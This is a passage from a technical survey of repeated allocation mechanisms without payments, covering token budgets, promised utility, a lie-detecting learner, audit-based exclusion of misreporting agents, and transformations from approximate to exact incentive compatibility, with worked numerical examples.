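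An agent with a fixed stock of reports does best to use the high ones for her high values. Suppose a report of 0.9 wins 90 per cent of the time and a report of 0.3 wins 30 per cent of the time. If she reports 0.9 for a value of 0.8 and 0.3 for a value of 0.4, she expects 0.84 in total, compared with 0.6 if she swaps the reports. When the stock matches F, this strategy means telling the truth, apart from small mismatches because her values will not occur exactly as often as F predicts.

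An artificial currency creates the cost by giving each agent a budget of tokens that are worthless outside the mechanism. Universities use such currencies to allocate course places, and food banks use them to allocate food. Artur Gorokh, Siddhartha Banerjee and Krishnamurthy Iyer showed how to convert any truthful mechanism with money into an approximately truthful one with tokens. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes the planner as estimating what each user would spend in the version with money and handing out about that many tokens. According to *To Spend or to Gain* (2024), this requires knowing every user's distribution exactly.

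In a second-price auction between two bidders with values uniform on [0, 1], for example, each pays 1/6 a round on average, so over 6,000 rounds each should get 1,000 tokens. If the distribution is really F(x) = x², each would pay 4/15 a round, and honest agents would run out after about 3,750 rounds. If the planner hands out too many tokens, agents end up with spare ones and have a reason to exaggerate their values.

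*Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a template whose budgets do not depend on F. An agent with share α gets αT tokens, and the winners' payments for each item must total at least one token, so the planner cannot give away more items than there are tokens. But an agent still has to judge what a token will buy later, which depends on F and on the other agents.

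The third method is promised utility, which Santiago Balseiro, Huseyin Gurkan and Peng Sun developed for this problem. The planner promises each agent an expected present value from future items and updates that promise over time. A higher report makes an agent more likely to win now and lowers her promise. With two agents whose values are uniform and an item that goes to the higher report, a report of v has to lower her promise by v²/2, which is what she would expect to pay in a second-price auction. With F(x) = x², the reduction has to be 2v³/3. For a report of 0.8, this is 0.341 instead of 0.32, so a planner with the wrong F lowers the promise by the wrong amount.

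*Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet) shows that when F is known, this approach can achieve exact honesty while losing at most on the order of √T in total welfare over T rounds, for any bounded distributions. If values have smooth densities, the total loss grows only logarithmically, because near-ties are common and the planner can reward or punish an agent in those rounds with little loss of welfare. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet point out that it is unclear how to adapt either tokens or promises to an unknown F, because both require calculations based on the distributions.

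### A learner and a detector

Yin and colleagues replace the known F with the other agents' reports. Their planner must give agent i a fixed share pᵢ of T items without using payments. All agents draw their values independently from the same unknown F. An agent who exaggerates her values cannot get more items than her share, but she can get better ones.

If the planner knew F, the best rule would add a fixed weight λᵢ to each agent's value and give the item to the agent with the highest sum. She would choose the weights so that each agent wins their share on average. With equal shares, all the weights are zero. If two uniform agents have shares of 3/4 and 1/4, the first agent's weight is about 0.293.

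The planner learns the weights in epochs that start in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Before each epoch, she pools all past reports into a single distribution and computes the weights that would be right if every agent drew from that distribution. She keeps these weights fixed until the next epoch. When an agent has received all her items, the remaining items go at random to agents who have not.

Meanwhile, a detector runs in every round. For each agent, it finds the largest gap between the distribution function of her reports and that of everybody else's. If this gap reaches

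32 × √(ln(256et/δ)/t)

in round t for any agent, the whole process stops and nobody gets another item. Here e is about 2.718, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails.

Yin and colleagues prove that under this mechanism, with probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than the order of √(nT log(nT/δ)) by lying while the others are honest. They also prove that if all agents are honest, then with the same probability every agent's total is within the same order of what the best rule for F would give her, or higher.

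### Why an undetected liar gains little

The first step in the proof shows that a liar who escapes the detector must report almost as if she were honest. After t rounds, the distribution of an honest agent's reports differs from F by on the order of 1/√t. The standard inequality for this requires independent reports, but a liar can base each report on what happened before. Yin and colleagues therefore prove a version that allows such dependence, with much larger constants. It implies that, if the detector has not stopped the process, the average distribution behind the liar's reports is probably within 64√(ln(256et/δ)/t) of F.

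The second step is the quota argument. Suppose the weights are fixed. If the liar's reports must match F exactly, her best plan is to use her highest reports for her highest values, which means reporting truthfully, so she gains nothing. If her reports may differ from F by Δ, her best plan is to raise every report by Δ in rank. This increases her chance of winning by at most Δ, so with values up to 1 she gains at most Δ per round.

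This bound is loose because it ignores the fixed shares. Suppose one of two agents with uniformly distributed types and equal shares adds 0.02 to every report, up to a maximum of 1. She earns 0.343 a round instead of 0.333 until she uses up her share, after 96 per cent of the rounds. Her total is 0.330T, less than she would have earned by reporting honestly.

While the weights stay fixed, a liar gains nothing by exaggerating for 1,000 rounds and understating for the next 1,000, even though the detector checks only the running total of reports. Her chance of winning depends only on her report, and her values come from F in every round, so her expected total payoff depends only on how often she pairs each value with each report. If her reports match F over the 2,000 rounds as a whole, the best pairing is again the truthful one, so controlling the average report is enough.

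The proof applies this argument within each epoch. If the distribution of a liar's reports is within 0.01 of F after 1,000 rounds and again after 2,000, the distribution of her reports in the second 1,000 rounds is within 0.03 of F.

She might also try to influence the weights. She can't do this when shares are equal, because the planner assumes that everybody draws from the same pooled distribution, which makes the right weights zero whatever anyone reports. When shares differ, reports can affect the weights. For example, with shares of 3/4 and 1/4, the learned weight is about 0.419 instead of 0.293 if one agent reports only 0 or 1.

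The last step in the proof bounds this effect. If the pooled distribution is within Δ of F, the wrong weights shift at most a fraction nΔ of the items between agents, and no agent's expected payoff changes by more than nΔ per round. With n reports per round, Δ is on the order of 1/√(nt) after t rounds, so the effect is on the order of √(n/t) in round t and √(nT) over the horizon. The same calculation bounds the shortfall when everybody is honest.

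### What the constants allow

In Yin and colleagues' example of two uniform agents with equal shares, an agent who reports only 0 or 1 gains T/24 over T rounds. The largest gap between her reports and honest ones is 1/2. With δ = 0.05, the detector's threshold stays above 1 until about round 19,900, so no reports could trigger it before then. The threshold does not fall to 1/2 until about round 86,000, by which time she has gained about 3,600.

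A more careful liar is never caught. Suppose she adds g to her reports when her value is above 1/2 and subtracts g when it is below, keeping every report between 0 and 1. She still wins half the items, the gap is g, and she gains

1/24 − (1/2 − g)³/3

per round. Over a million rounds, she can keep g just under the detector's final threshold of 0.155. This gains her about 28,000, or 8 per cent more than the 333,000 she would get from honest reporting. The proven bound is much looser. With two agents and δ = 0.05, it exceeds T until T is about 24 million, so it gives no information before then. In this example, no strategy can gain more than T/24 on average, since an agent can do no better than to get the half of the items that she values most. The bound does not fall below that until T is about 15 billion.

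A planner could use a lower threshold, as long as chance differences between honest agents rarely exceed it. For two agents and a million rounds, about 6/√t is enough. The planner would then catch the agent who reports only 0 or 1 after about 150 rounds, and the careful liar could gain only about 1,500. The proof still works with this threshold, but its bound on the gain falls only to roughly a third of its earlier value, because most of what remains comes from the inequality for reports that adapt to the past.

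The bound on honest agents' shortfall has better constants. With two agents and a million rounds, the bound is about 81,000, a quarter of what each agent would get under the best rule.

### Two liars, a costly stop and honest differences

The theorem covers one liar among honest agents. If both agents in the example report only 0 or 1, their reports look the same to the detector, so it never reacts. Each gets 0.3125 a round instead of the 0.333 they would get if both were honest, but neither gains by returning to honesty alone. Against a rival who reports only 0 or 1, any report strictly between them wins half the time whatever the agent's value, so honest reporting gives her only 0.25 a round. It would also make her reports differ from her rival's and eventually stop the process. Apart from effects near the end, reporting only 0 or 1 is therefore a second equilibrium, in which total welfare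 is 5T/8 instead of 2T/3.

In larger groups, agents who tell the same lie partly hide one another. If m of n agents lie in the same way, the gap for each of them is multiplied by (n − m)/(n − 1). With five liars among ten agents, each can tell a lie 1.8 times as large before triggering the detector.

The planner must also be willing to stop. In the example, lying reduces the group's welfare by 1/24 per round, while stopping reduces it by 2/3, which is 16 times as much. A planner who cared about welfare would rather continue, and the detector would not deter agents who expected this. She could instead allocate the remaining items by lottery according to the fixed shares. Each agent would then get 0.25 a round, so the liar would still do worse than by being honest. The bound on the gain would still hold, because the proof requires only that a liar gets no more after the stop than an honest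 agent would.

Stopping also lets any participant end the process for everyone, for example by always reporting 0. Yin and colleagues warn that agents in real applications may act in bad faith, and that critical uses would need much more validation.

The comparison works only if all the agents have the same distribution, an assumption Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet call crucial to the result. If one honest agent's values are uniform on [0, 1] and another's on [0.1, 1.1], the gap between their reports settles at 0.1. The original detector would stop the process after about 2.5 million rounds, and the tighter one after about 3,600, although nobody has lied. Making the detector more sensitive to lies also makes it more sensitive to honest differences. Yin and colleagues expect that agents with different distributions would require a completely different way of detecting and discouraging lies.

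## Without payments and with agents who differ: auditing the winners

The detector of Yin and colleagues works only if all agents share one distribution. If each agent i instead draws her values from her own distribution Fᵢ, an agent who keeps reporting high values may be exaggerating or may need the item more than the others do.

A planner who can't charge payments and doesn't know the distributions has few alternatives. She would need the distributions to calculate token budgets or promised utilities. Records from an earlier scheme can't replace them if agents had reasons to lie under that scheme too. She can give each agent a fixed share of the items without knowing the distributions, but no set of shares suits every case. If one agent always values the item at 1/3 and another always at 2/3, equal shares yield an average of 1/6 less per round than giving every item to the second agent.

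Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025, revised May 2026) also let the planner pay for an audit after she hands over an item, to find out what it was really worth to the winner. A food bank, for example, could check how a charity used a delivery. They show that on the order of log T audits can make up for not knowing the distributions.

### Checking claims before or after the decision

Economists call this costly state verification. Dai and colleagues trace it to a 1979 paper by Robert Townsend, and the version without payments to Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*. In that version, a planner has one object to give away and can check an agent's reported value before giving her the object. The best rule names a favoured agent, who gets the object unchecked unless another agent reports a value above a threshold. The planner then checks the agent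 who reported the highest value and gives her the object only if her report is true.

The threshold depends on the value distribution F. Suppose there are two agents with uniform values and a check costs 0.08. If the other agent's value is r, checking and giving the object to the agent with the higher value yields (1 + r²)/2 − 0.08 on average, while giving it to the favoured agent without a check yields 1/2. Checking is worthwhile when r is above 0.4. If F(x) = x², the threshold rises to about 0.62.

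A planner who checks before the decision can withhold the whole object from a liar. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study a planner who checks the winner afterwards and can impose only a limited penalty, which makes exaggeration harder to deter. With many agents, her best rule is to draw the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone who reports above a threshold and some of those who report below it.

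The planner in Dai and colleagues' model has even less power. She can't take the item back or fine the winner, and can punish a liar only by ignoring the liar's reports in every later round. How much this hurts depends on what the liar would otherwise have received, which the planner doesn't know.

### Auditing at a fixed rate

In the simpler of the two mechanisms, the agent with the highest report wins, and the planner audits her with a fixed probability p. If the audit contradicts the report, the planner excludes her permanently.

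A lie can gain an agent at most 1, the highest possible value of one item, and with probability p she loses everything she expects from later rounds. Honesty is therefore best for anyone who expects more than 1/p from later rounds. The others may lie, but they can't do much damage.

The proof of the regret bound doesn't need anybody to be honest. Agent i could always choose to report truthfully, and the planner would then never exclude her. She would miss an item that she values most only when a rival won it by exaggerating. Each such win exposes the rival to exclusion with probability p, so a rival manages about 1/p of them on average, and the n − 1 rivals together manage (n − 1)/p. In equilibrium agent i does at least as well as she would by being honest, so her total payoff is at most (n − 1)/p below what she would get if everybody were honest. Adding this up over the agents gives

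regret ≤ n(n − 1)/p, with pT audits on average.

The regret bound holds in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium. With five agents and a million rounds, auditing 1 per cent of winners (10,000 audits) keeps regret below 2,000. Halving the number of audits doubles the bound.

### Auditing less when an agent has more to lose

A fixed audit rate is higher than necessary for agents who have a lot to lose and too low for those who have little. Agents also have less to lose as the game nears its end. Dai and colleagues therefore let the audit probability vary.

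Let uᵢ be agent i's average payoff per round if everybody is honest and the agent with the highest value always wins. With R rounds remaining, she expects to earn about R × uᵢ, so an audit probability of 1/(R × uᵢ) is enough to deter her from exaggerating. Once R × uᵢ falls below 1, no threat of exclusion can deter her. The planner then audits every win, so an agent can win at most once by exaggerating.

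If five agents have values uniform on [0.1, 1], uᵢ is 0.17. The planner would audit one winner in 170,000 at the start of a million rounds and one in 17 with 100 rounds left, which comes to about 77 audits in all. But she would need to know uᵢ. The formula she can use is

audit probability = 4(1 + n²) / (R × q̂ᵢ × c), or 1 if this is larger than 1,

where q̂ᵢ is an estimate of qᵢ, the share of rounds that agent i would win if everybody were honest. The number c is a minimum value. Dai and colleagues assume that at least one agent always values the item at c or more, and that the planner knows c but not necessarily who that agent is. An honest winner's value is then at least c, so uᵢ is at least c × qᵢ. The planner leaves the item unallocated if nobody reports c or more. If she has another use for the item that is worth c, she can treat that use as an extra agent, and the assumption holds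 automatically.

In the uniform example, the formula makes an audit 884 times as likely as it would ideally be. Using the minimum value of 0.1 instead of the average winning value of 0.85 accounts for a factor of 8.5. A factor of 4 allows for errors in the estimate. The remaining factor of 26, from 1 + n², covers uncertainty about what an agent's future is worth to her in equilibrium.

### Estimating how often an agent should win

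The planner estimates qᵢ by counting wins, instead of estimating uᵢ directly from the winners' reports, which are easy to distort. Her estimate is the fraction of rounds that agent i has won since the start, or since the last exclusion if there has been one. She restarts the count after each exclusion because the remaining agents then win more often. She audits every win by an agent until she has accepted an estimate for that agent.

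An agent can still influence the estimate, and she can choose when to do so. Suppose that with honest agents, the estimate would be badly wrong with probability 1/T. An agent could report honestly for the first half of the sample, then calculate how likely the estimate is to fail given what has happened so far. If chance has pushed that probability above 1/√T, she starts to manipulate, and otherwise she stays honest. Because the probability averages 1/T, it can exceed 1/√T at most a fraction 1/√T of the time. The planner can guarantee only this weaker bound, so over a million rounds the guaranteed failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand.

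### Letting agents flag a bad estimate

The agents know the distributions, so they can tell when an estimate is wrong. Each time an agent without an accepted estimate wins, the planner publishes a new estimate for that agent and asks everybody whether it is biased. If anyone flags it, the planner discards it, keeps auditing all of that agent's wins, and publishes another estimate after the next win. In the equilibrium that Dai and colleagues construct, an agent flags her own estimate if it is less than a quarter of the true rate, and flags a rival's if it is more than four times the true rate.

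Suppose one of five agents should win only one round in 10,000 but happens to win early, so the planner estimates her winning rate at 0.5. With a million rounds to go and c = 0.1, the planner would audit her with a probability of about 0.2 per cent, whereas with the correct rate it would audit every one of her wins. She could report 1 in every round and win about 480 items before an audit caught her. If her value is usually about 0.3, these are worth 144 to her, while honesty would bring her about 100 items worth at most 1 each. Her rivals would lose those 480 items, so they want the planner to discard the estimate.

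The motive to flag is weaker than this example suggests. If there are two or more rivals, each can expect another to flag the estimate, so her own flag makes no difference. An agent whose estimate is too low is audited too often, but an honest agent loses nothing from an accurate audit. Flagging is still a best response in both cases, but only because she loses nothing by it.

Agents also lose nothing by flagging correct estimates. If everyone flags every estimate, no one can gain by stopping, because a single flag is enough to trigger an audit. This is also an equilibrium, in which the planner audits every win. Regret stays low, but she makes a million audits over a million rounds. One careless or spiteful participant could have the same effect. The algorithm as Dai and colleagues print it even asks agents the planner has already excluded. Those agents have nothing to lose, so a planner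 would do better to ask only those still taking part.

The theorem for this mechanism guarantees only that some equilibrium has both low regret and few audits. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) instead designs audit policies for the worst equilibrium, but it leaves open how to extend its guarantees to a finite number of agents.

### The proof by way of a simpler game

Truthful reporting is not an equilibrium of the adaptive mechanism, because agents have little to lose from misreporting near the end. The revelation principle can't produce a truthful version without knowledge of the distributions. Dai and colleagues find an equilibrium by first studying an easier game.

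In the easier game, an agent's report may depend only on her value, the round number and who is still taking part. She may not exaggerate while the audit formula, computed with her true winning rate and without the factor of 4, gives a probability of 1 or less. Once the formula gives more than 1, she may report anything, but the planner will certainly exclude her if she wins by exaggerating.

In this game, an honest agent misses an item that she values more than her rivals do only if a rival exaggerates, and each rival can win that way once. Over R rounds, her equilibrium payoff is therefore at least R × uᵢ − n. Since the agents together can't get more than the best possible total, and every other agent j gets at least R × uⱼ − n, no agent gets more than R × uᵢ + n(n − 1). Adding the lower bounds for all n agents gives a regret of at most n².

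The proof then shows that the same reports are an equilibrium without the restrictions. Flagging ensures that no accepted estimate is more than four times the true value. So whenever the restricted game lets an agent exaggerate, the real mechanism audits her with certainty, and payoffs in the two games are the same.

Now suppose that an agent exaggerates earlier, when the easier game forbids it. She gains at most 1 in that round, and with probability p she loses a future worth at most R × uᵢ + n(n − 1). If she is honest, her future is worth at least R × uᵢ − n. Honesty is better if

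p ≥ (1 + n²)/(R × uᵢ),

and the audit formula always meets this condition. She can't gain by reacting to details of the history either, because her rivals take no notice of them.

The proof assumes that the easier game has an equilibrium. One is not guaranteed to exist when reports can be any number, because an agent's payoff jumps as her report passes a rival's.

In this equilibrium, no agent wins by exaggerating while R × uᵢ is above n. With five uniform agents, such wins can occur only in about the last 30 rounds. Agents may occasionally underreport to let a rival who is about to exaggerate win and drop out. They miss at most 2n³/c items this way on average, or 2,500 with five agents and c = 0.1. The regret bound already includes these missed items, but they distort the estimates and so lead to more audits.

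### How many audits it takes

Dai and colleagues prove that the adaptive mechanism has an equilibrium with regret of at most n² and a number of audits on the order of n³ log T / c. With five agents who each win a fifth of the rounds, c = 0.1 and exact estimates, the audit probability is 5,200/R, where R is the number of rounds left. Over a million rounds, the planner audits all of the last 5,200 winners and about 27,300 earlier ones, roughly 32,500 in total.

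| Rounds | Audits, adaptive | Regret bound, adaptive | Regret bound, fixed rate with as many audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8,600 | 25 | 23 |
| 1 million | 32,500 | 25 | 615 |
| 100 million | 56,500 | 25 | 35,400 |

Over 10,000 rounds, the adaptive mechanism has no advantage, because it audits 86 per cent of them. If each of the five agents has values uniform on [0.1, 1], the fixed rate would do much better over a million rounds than its bound of 615 implies, because auditing 3.25 per cent of winners is enough to keep such agents reporting truthfully until the last few hundred rounds. The adaptive mechanism helps most when some agents win rarely and so have little to lose from the start.

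The audit counts in the table are also lower than the proof guarantees. An accepted estimate may be four times too low, which would raise the count over a million rounds to about 101,000. The proof also allows for about 35,000 audits caused by estimation and underreporting, so it guarantees a total of at most about 136,000. A fixed audit rate with that many audits has a regret bound of 147.

Which mechanism is better depends on what an audit costs. If it costs 0.01, on a scale where the highest value is 1, the adaptive mechanism's 32,500 audits and regret of 25 add up to 350. The best fixed rate is then about 4.5 per cent, and its audits and regret bound add up to 894. If an audit costs 0.1, the best fixed rate is better, with a total of 2,828 against 3,275 for the adaptive mechanism. Over a million rounds, the two break even at a cost of about 0.07. Over 100 million rounds, the adaptive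 mechanism is better even if an audit costs as much as the most valuable item.

### What no mechanism can avoid

Some regret is inevitable. Dai and colleagues describe one agent who always values the item at 2/3 and n − 1 others who nearly always value it at 1/3. Each of the others has a 1/(8T) chance of valuing it at 1 in each round, so she expects only 1/8 of a high-value round in the whole game. If the planner believed every claim of a high value, she would gain by making a false one, because she would get an item worth 1/3 to her and lose almost nothing by being excluded afterwards. The planner therefore has to refuse some genuine claims or accept some false ones. Regret is at least (n − 1)/64 even if the planner knows the distributions and audits every winner. For five agents this is about 0.06, far below the bound of 25.

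They also prove that a planner who makes almost no audits must have regret on the order of √(T/log T). In their example, agent 1 always values the item at 2/3, and agent 2 values it at 1 in a third of the rounds and at 1/3 in the rest. Over a million rounds, agent 2 can claim a high value in 269 more rounds than she should. The number of genuine high values varies by about 470 by chance, so the planner can't detect the extra claims from the reports.

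This result is weaker than it looks. It applies only to a planner whose expected number of audits over the whole game is below about 1/2,700, and the last step of the printed proof drops a large constant. The proof ends with a regret of at least a quarter of √(T/log T), or 67 over a million rounds, but the inequality before that step supports a regret of only about 0.1.

A planner who audits can do better than any planner who knows the distributions fully but cannot audit. According to *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, if values come from a discrete set and honesty has to be exactly optimal, the planner without audits generally loses on the order of √T over T rounds. With audits, the loss stays below n² however long the game lasts.

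### Audits that give the wrong answer

The 2025 conference version of *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Distributional Information* assumed that audits always reveal the true value. The 2026 revision considers two kinds of audit error and leaves the mechanism unchanged.

In one case, the winner can shift the result of an audit by up to a fixed margin, for instance by tidying up her records. The guarantees are the same as with perfect audits, because everybody can exaggerate by the margin without risk, and if they all do, the agent with the highest value still has the highest report. The planner doesn't need to know the margin. This argument requires that all agents can distort audits equally well and that reports can exceed the highest possible value. If the highest report allowed is 1 and the margin is 0.1, everyone with a value above 0.9 reports 1, and the planner can't rank them.

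Random errors do more harm, because they can lead the planner to exclude an honest agent for good. When each audit has a small probability of error, Dai and colleagues prove only an approximate equilibrium. The most an agent can gain by deviating is on the order of the error rate times n³ T log T / c, and the regret is on the order of that amount plus n². If the error rate is at most 1/√T, both grow no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors.

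For five agents, a million rounds and c = 0.1, an error rate of 1/√T is one in a thousand, and the bound is about 17 million even without its constant. It does not fall below T until T is about 640 million. Errors at this rate can exclude honest agents, so the bound is not large merely because the proof is loose. In the example above, the planner audits each agent with a probability of about 1,040/R per round. If every error makes an honest winner look like a liar, each agent has about an even chance of being excluded by the halfway point.

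A planner with unreliable audits should therefore repeat any audit that an agent fails before excluding her. If errors are independent, an honest winner fails both checks with probability one in a million. Over 32,500 audits, the planner would then expect to exclude 0.03 honest agents instead of all five, and would need a few dozen extra checks.

### Who the guarantee covers

Agents must know one another's distributions, both to play the equilibrium and to judge whether an estimate is biased. A few research teams that share equipment may know these distributions, but thousands of applicants to a public programme would not, and honest agents who don't know the true rates can't reliably flag biased estimates. Each agent's value must also be independent of the other agents' values and of her own past values, which would not hold for a charity whose need grows for months at a time.

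The planner must be willing to exclude an agent who still has much to gain, even though this lowers welfare. With five uniform agents, excluding one lowers welfare from 0.85 to 0.82 a round, while the excluded agent loses 0.17. This threat is therefore more credible than the detector's, which is to end the allocation for everybody when one agent lies. But the other four agents each gain about 0.035 a round from an exclusion, so the planner should not let them carry out the audits.

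Agents must also be patient, whereas delaying the use of reports requires them to be impatient. Dai and colleagues assume that an agent cares equally about all T rounds, so she has a lot to lose for most of the game. With a discount factor of 0.9 and five agents whose values are uniform, the future is never worth more than 1.53 to an agent, however many rounds remain. An agent with a value near 0.69 gains the most by claiming 1, about 0.56 on average. To deter her, the planner would have to audit at least 37 per cent of winners in every round, so the number of audits would grow in proportion to T.

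## Checking a stated guarantee and testing a running mechanism

Two mechanisms labeled "approximately BIC" can differ by a factor of T in how much an agent can gain by lying, so a designer comparing the mechanisms described so far cannot rely on such labels alone.

### Questions for a theorem

1. Who knows the type distribution F, and do agents need it to work out their best reports?
2. Does the bound on the gain from lying apply to one round or to the whole horizon?
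3. Does the bound hold on average or with high probability, and whose types does the average cover?
4. Does honesty stay optimal after every history, or only as a plan made at the start?
5. Does the result cover every equilibrium or only one?
6. How patient may agents be, and does the designer have to know a limit on H in advance?
7. What must the designer commit to, and would she want to break that commitment later?
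8. Does the regret bound assume that reports are truthful?
9. For the designer's own T, n and H, is the bound smaller than the worst possible outcome?

*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) distinguishes two bounds on the gain from misreporting. One holds for each type an agent might have, and the weaker one also averages over her own type. Under the weaker bound, an average gain of 0.01 could mean that one type in a hundred gains 1. Researchers who train neural networks to act as auctions often use another measure, the average amount an agent could gain if she saw everybody else's report before choosing her own. The half-price rule is exactly BIC for two uniform bidders, but a bidder who could see her rival's report would gain 0.125 on average, on top of the 0.167 she expects from reporting honestly.

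The table applies the questions to eight mechanisms from the earlier sections. The last column gives the size of each guarantee over a million rounds, using the examples from those sections.

| Mechanism | Must agents know F? | What the theorem limits | Histories and equilibria | Patience allowed | Designer commits to | Regret bound assumes honesty? | Over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
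| Personal reserves (Kanoria and Nazerzadeh) | No | Expected gain: zero | Every history, one equilibrium | Any | Ignoring a bidder's own bids when setting her reserve | Yes | Within about 1% of the best revenue, if the constant is 1 |
| Lottery with penalties (Huh and Kandasamy) | No | Expected gain: zero | Every history, one equilibrium | H below a preset limit | Random penalty rounds | Yes | Regret up to 243,000 of a possible 2 million |
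| Noisy prices (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | Distance of reports from values | Every history, all equilibria | H below a preset limit | Random prices, private bids | No | Uninformative |
| Epochs and test prices (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet) | Yes | Distance of reports from values in most rounds | From the start, some equilibrium | Discount factor below 1 | Fixed prices within epochs, random tests | No | Uninformative |
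| Running accounts (Chassang and Kapon) | No | Average gain per round | Every history if modified, one equilibrium | High patience required | Ignoring some reports of agents in debt | Yes | Gain up to 0.034 a round |
| Detector (Yin and colleagues) | No | Total gain, with high probability | From the start, one equilibrium | All rounds count equally | Ending the allocation | Yes | Uninformative |
| Fixed-rate audits (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet) | Yes | Regret only | Every history, all equilibria | All rounds count equally | Excluding liars for good | No | Regret below 2,000 with 10,000 audits |
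| Adaptive audits (same paper) | Yes | Regret and number of audits | Every history, some equilibrium | All rounds count equally | Excluding liars for good | No | Regret up to 25 with at most 136,000 audits |

The assumption that agents report honestly is mild for personal reserves and the lottery, because honesty is exactly optimal for each agent when the others are honest. For the running accounts and the detector, honesty is only approximately optimal, so the regret bound depends on agents forgoing a small gain from misreporting.

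### What a small gain bound is worth

Yin and colleagues argue that agents will plausibly be truthful if truth is an approximate equilibrium, and they note that this reasoning is common in the field. It is less safe for larger bidders. *Dynamic Mechanism Design in the Field* reports tests on advertising data in which a mechanism that adapts to past bids raised revenue by 17 per cent and left buyers with a relative regret, or potential gain from lying, of less than 0.2 per cent. If that is a share of the buyer's surplus, an advertiser with a yearly surplus of $100,000 could gain less than $200 and would not bother. One with a surplus of $100 million could gain up to $200,000, enough to pay for an analyst.

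The argument is also weak when the lie is simple, such as bidding 5 per cent less on everything. An intermediary can program such a lie once and use it for thousands of clients.

Even if agents tell only lies that gain them very little, the designer can lose a great deal. Suppose nine buyers in ten value an item at 1 and the rest value it at 1/2. The seller sells the item for 1 to anyone who reports 1, and pays 0.001, without giving the item, to anyone who reports 1/2. No buyer can gain more than 0.001 by lying, so the rule is ε-BIC with ε = 0.001, and honest reports would earn the seller about 0.90 per buyer. But a buyer with value 1 gains nothing from honesty and 0.001 from lying. If all such buyers lie, the seller loses 0.001 per buyer. A regret bound proved for exactly truthful reports therefore need not hold if agents take the gains that ε permits.

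The seller can repair this rule by lowering the price to 0.998. Buying then gives a surplus of 0.002, which exceeds the payment for declining, and her revenue barely changes.

### How repeat bidders behave

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied bids from June 2002 to June 2003 in 1,000 leading markets run by Overture, which sold advertising places beside search results. Advertisers paid their own bids per click and could change them at any time. Suppose a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. They outbid each other by a cent at a time until the price passes $0.60. The first then drops to the minimum of $0.05, the second follows to $0.06, and the climb starts again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords during most of the year. Some advertisers used an Overture program to adjust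 their bids automatically.

If each price step lasts equally long, the average price in this example is about $0.33, while a second-price auction with honest bids would earn $0.60. To estimate the loss in real markets, Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value and calculated what VCG payments would have raised. VCG revenue would have been 7 per cent higher on average for keywords with at least ten bidders, but 34 per cent lower across all keywords. They consider the keywords with more bidders more relevant because markets were growing. The estimates are lower bounds because an advertiser's value may exceed its highest bid.

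By 2005, Google and Yahoo! had moved to rules based on the second-price auction. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the top advertisement for ten search phrases about every seven minutes for 12 days. The median time an advertiser stayed on top was 14 minutes on both sites. They could not see the bids, so the changes could have had technical causes, but the value of a click is unlikely to change that often.

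Gabbard, Kulesza and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search*, found more "jamming" in real auctions than they would expect if bidders drew their bids independently from a fixed distribution. Jamming means bidding just below a rival to raise what the rival pays. A designer who estimated F from these bids would mistake them for the bidders' values.

These advertisers were reacting to rivals' current bids, not trying to influence a rule that learned from them. Still, their behavior shows that repeat bidders will automate the pursuit of one-cent gains, so it is risky to rely on bidders to ignore small gains.

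### Turning approximate honesty into exact honesty

The price cut in the example works whenever no lie gains a buyer more than ε and payments are between 0 and 1. Suppose the seller reduces every payment by a fraction η. If a buyer of type t prefers to report t′ after the cut, that lie would have gained her at most ε before it, and the cut adds η times p(t′) − p(t) to her gain. She therefore switches only if p(t′) is at least p(t) − ε/η. The seller loses at most η from the cut and ε/η from the switch. Setting η = √ε minimises this total at 2√ε, which is 0.02 if ε is 0.0001. If the seller then gives each buyer the option she prefers at the reduced prices, truthful reporting is exactly optimal. With one buyer, the seller can do all this without knowing F.

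With several agents, one agent's favourite option depends on how often the others make each report, and those frequencies change once the others start switching. Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg dealt with this in 2012 by adapting a method Jason Hartline and colleagues had developed for welfare. For each agent, the designer draws two lists of types from F and hides the agent's own report in the first. The designer then calculates what each type in the first list would get from making each report in the second, and pairs the lists to make the total as large as possible. In the original mechanism, the designer replaces the agent's report with the one it was paired with. If the agent is honest, her type is a draw from F like the rest of her list, so the replacement is also distributed according to F, and the other agents face the same distribution as before.

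The calculation averages over everyone else's types, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Estimating the averages from samples is faster, but the mechanism is then no longer exactly truthful. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example like this one. One pairing always pays 0.05. Another pays 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses about 0.056, so it is also worth 0.05 on average. An exactly truthful matching has to treat the two alike, but a designer who takes ten samples and drops pairings that look unprofitable always keeps the first and drops the second 35 per cent of the time.

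Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by building on a technique that uses samples to make a random choice with exactly the right odds, without first estimating the averages. They give two transformations that run in polynomial time:

- One needs only samples from F and loses revenue on the order of n√ε. The designer must be free to leave any agent out.
- The other works for any set of outcomes and loses on the order of nmε, where m is the number of possible types, but requires full knowledge of F.

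With ten agents, 20 types and ε = 0.0001, the losses are 0.1 and 0.02, ignoring constants. Conitzer and Feng (2020), in *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*, give a transformation that loses no welfare and little revenue, and they prove that this revenue loss is the smallest possible without losing welfare.

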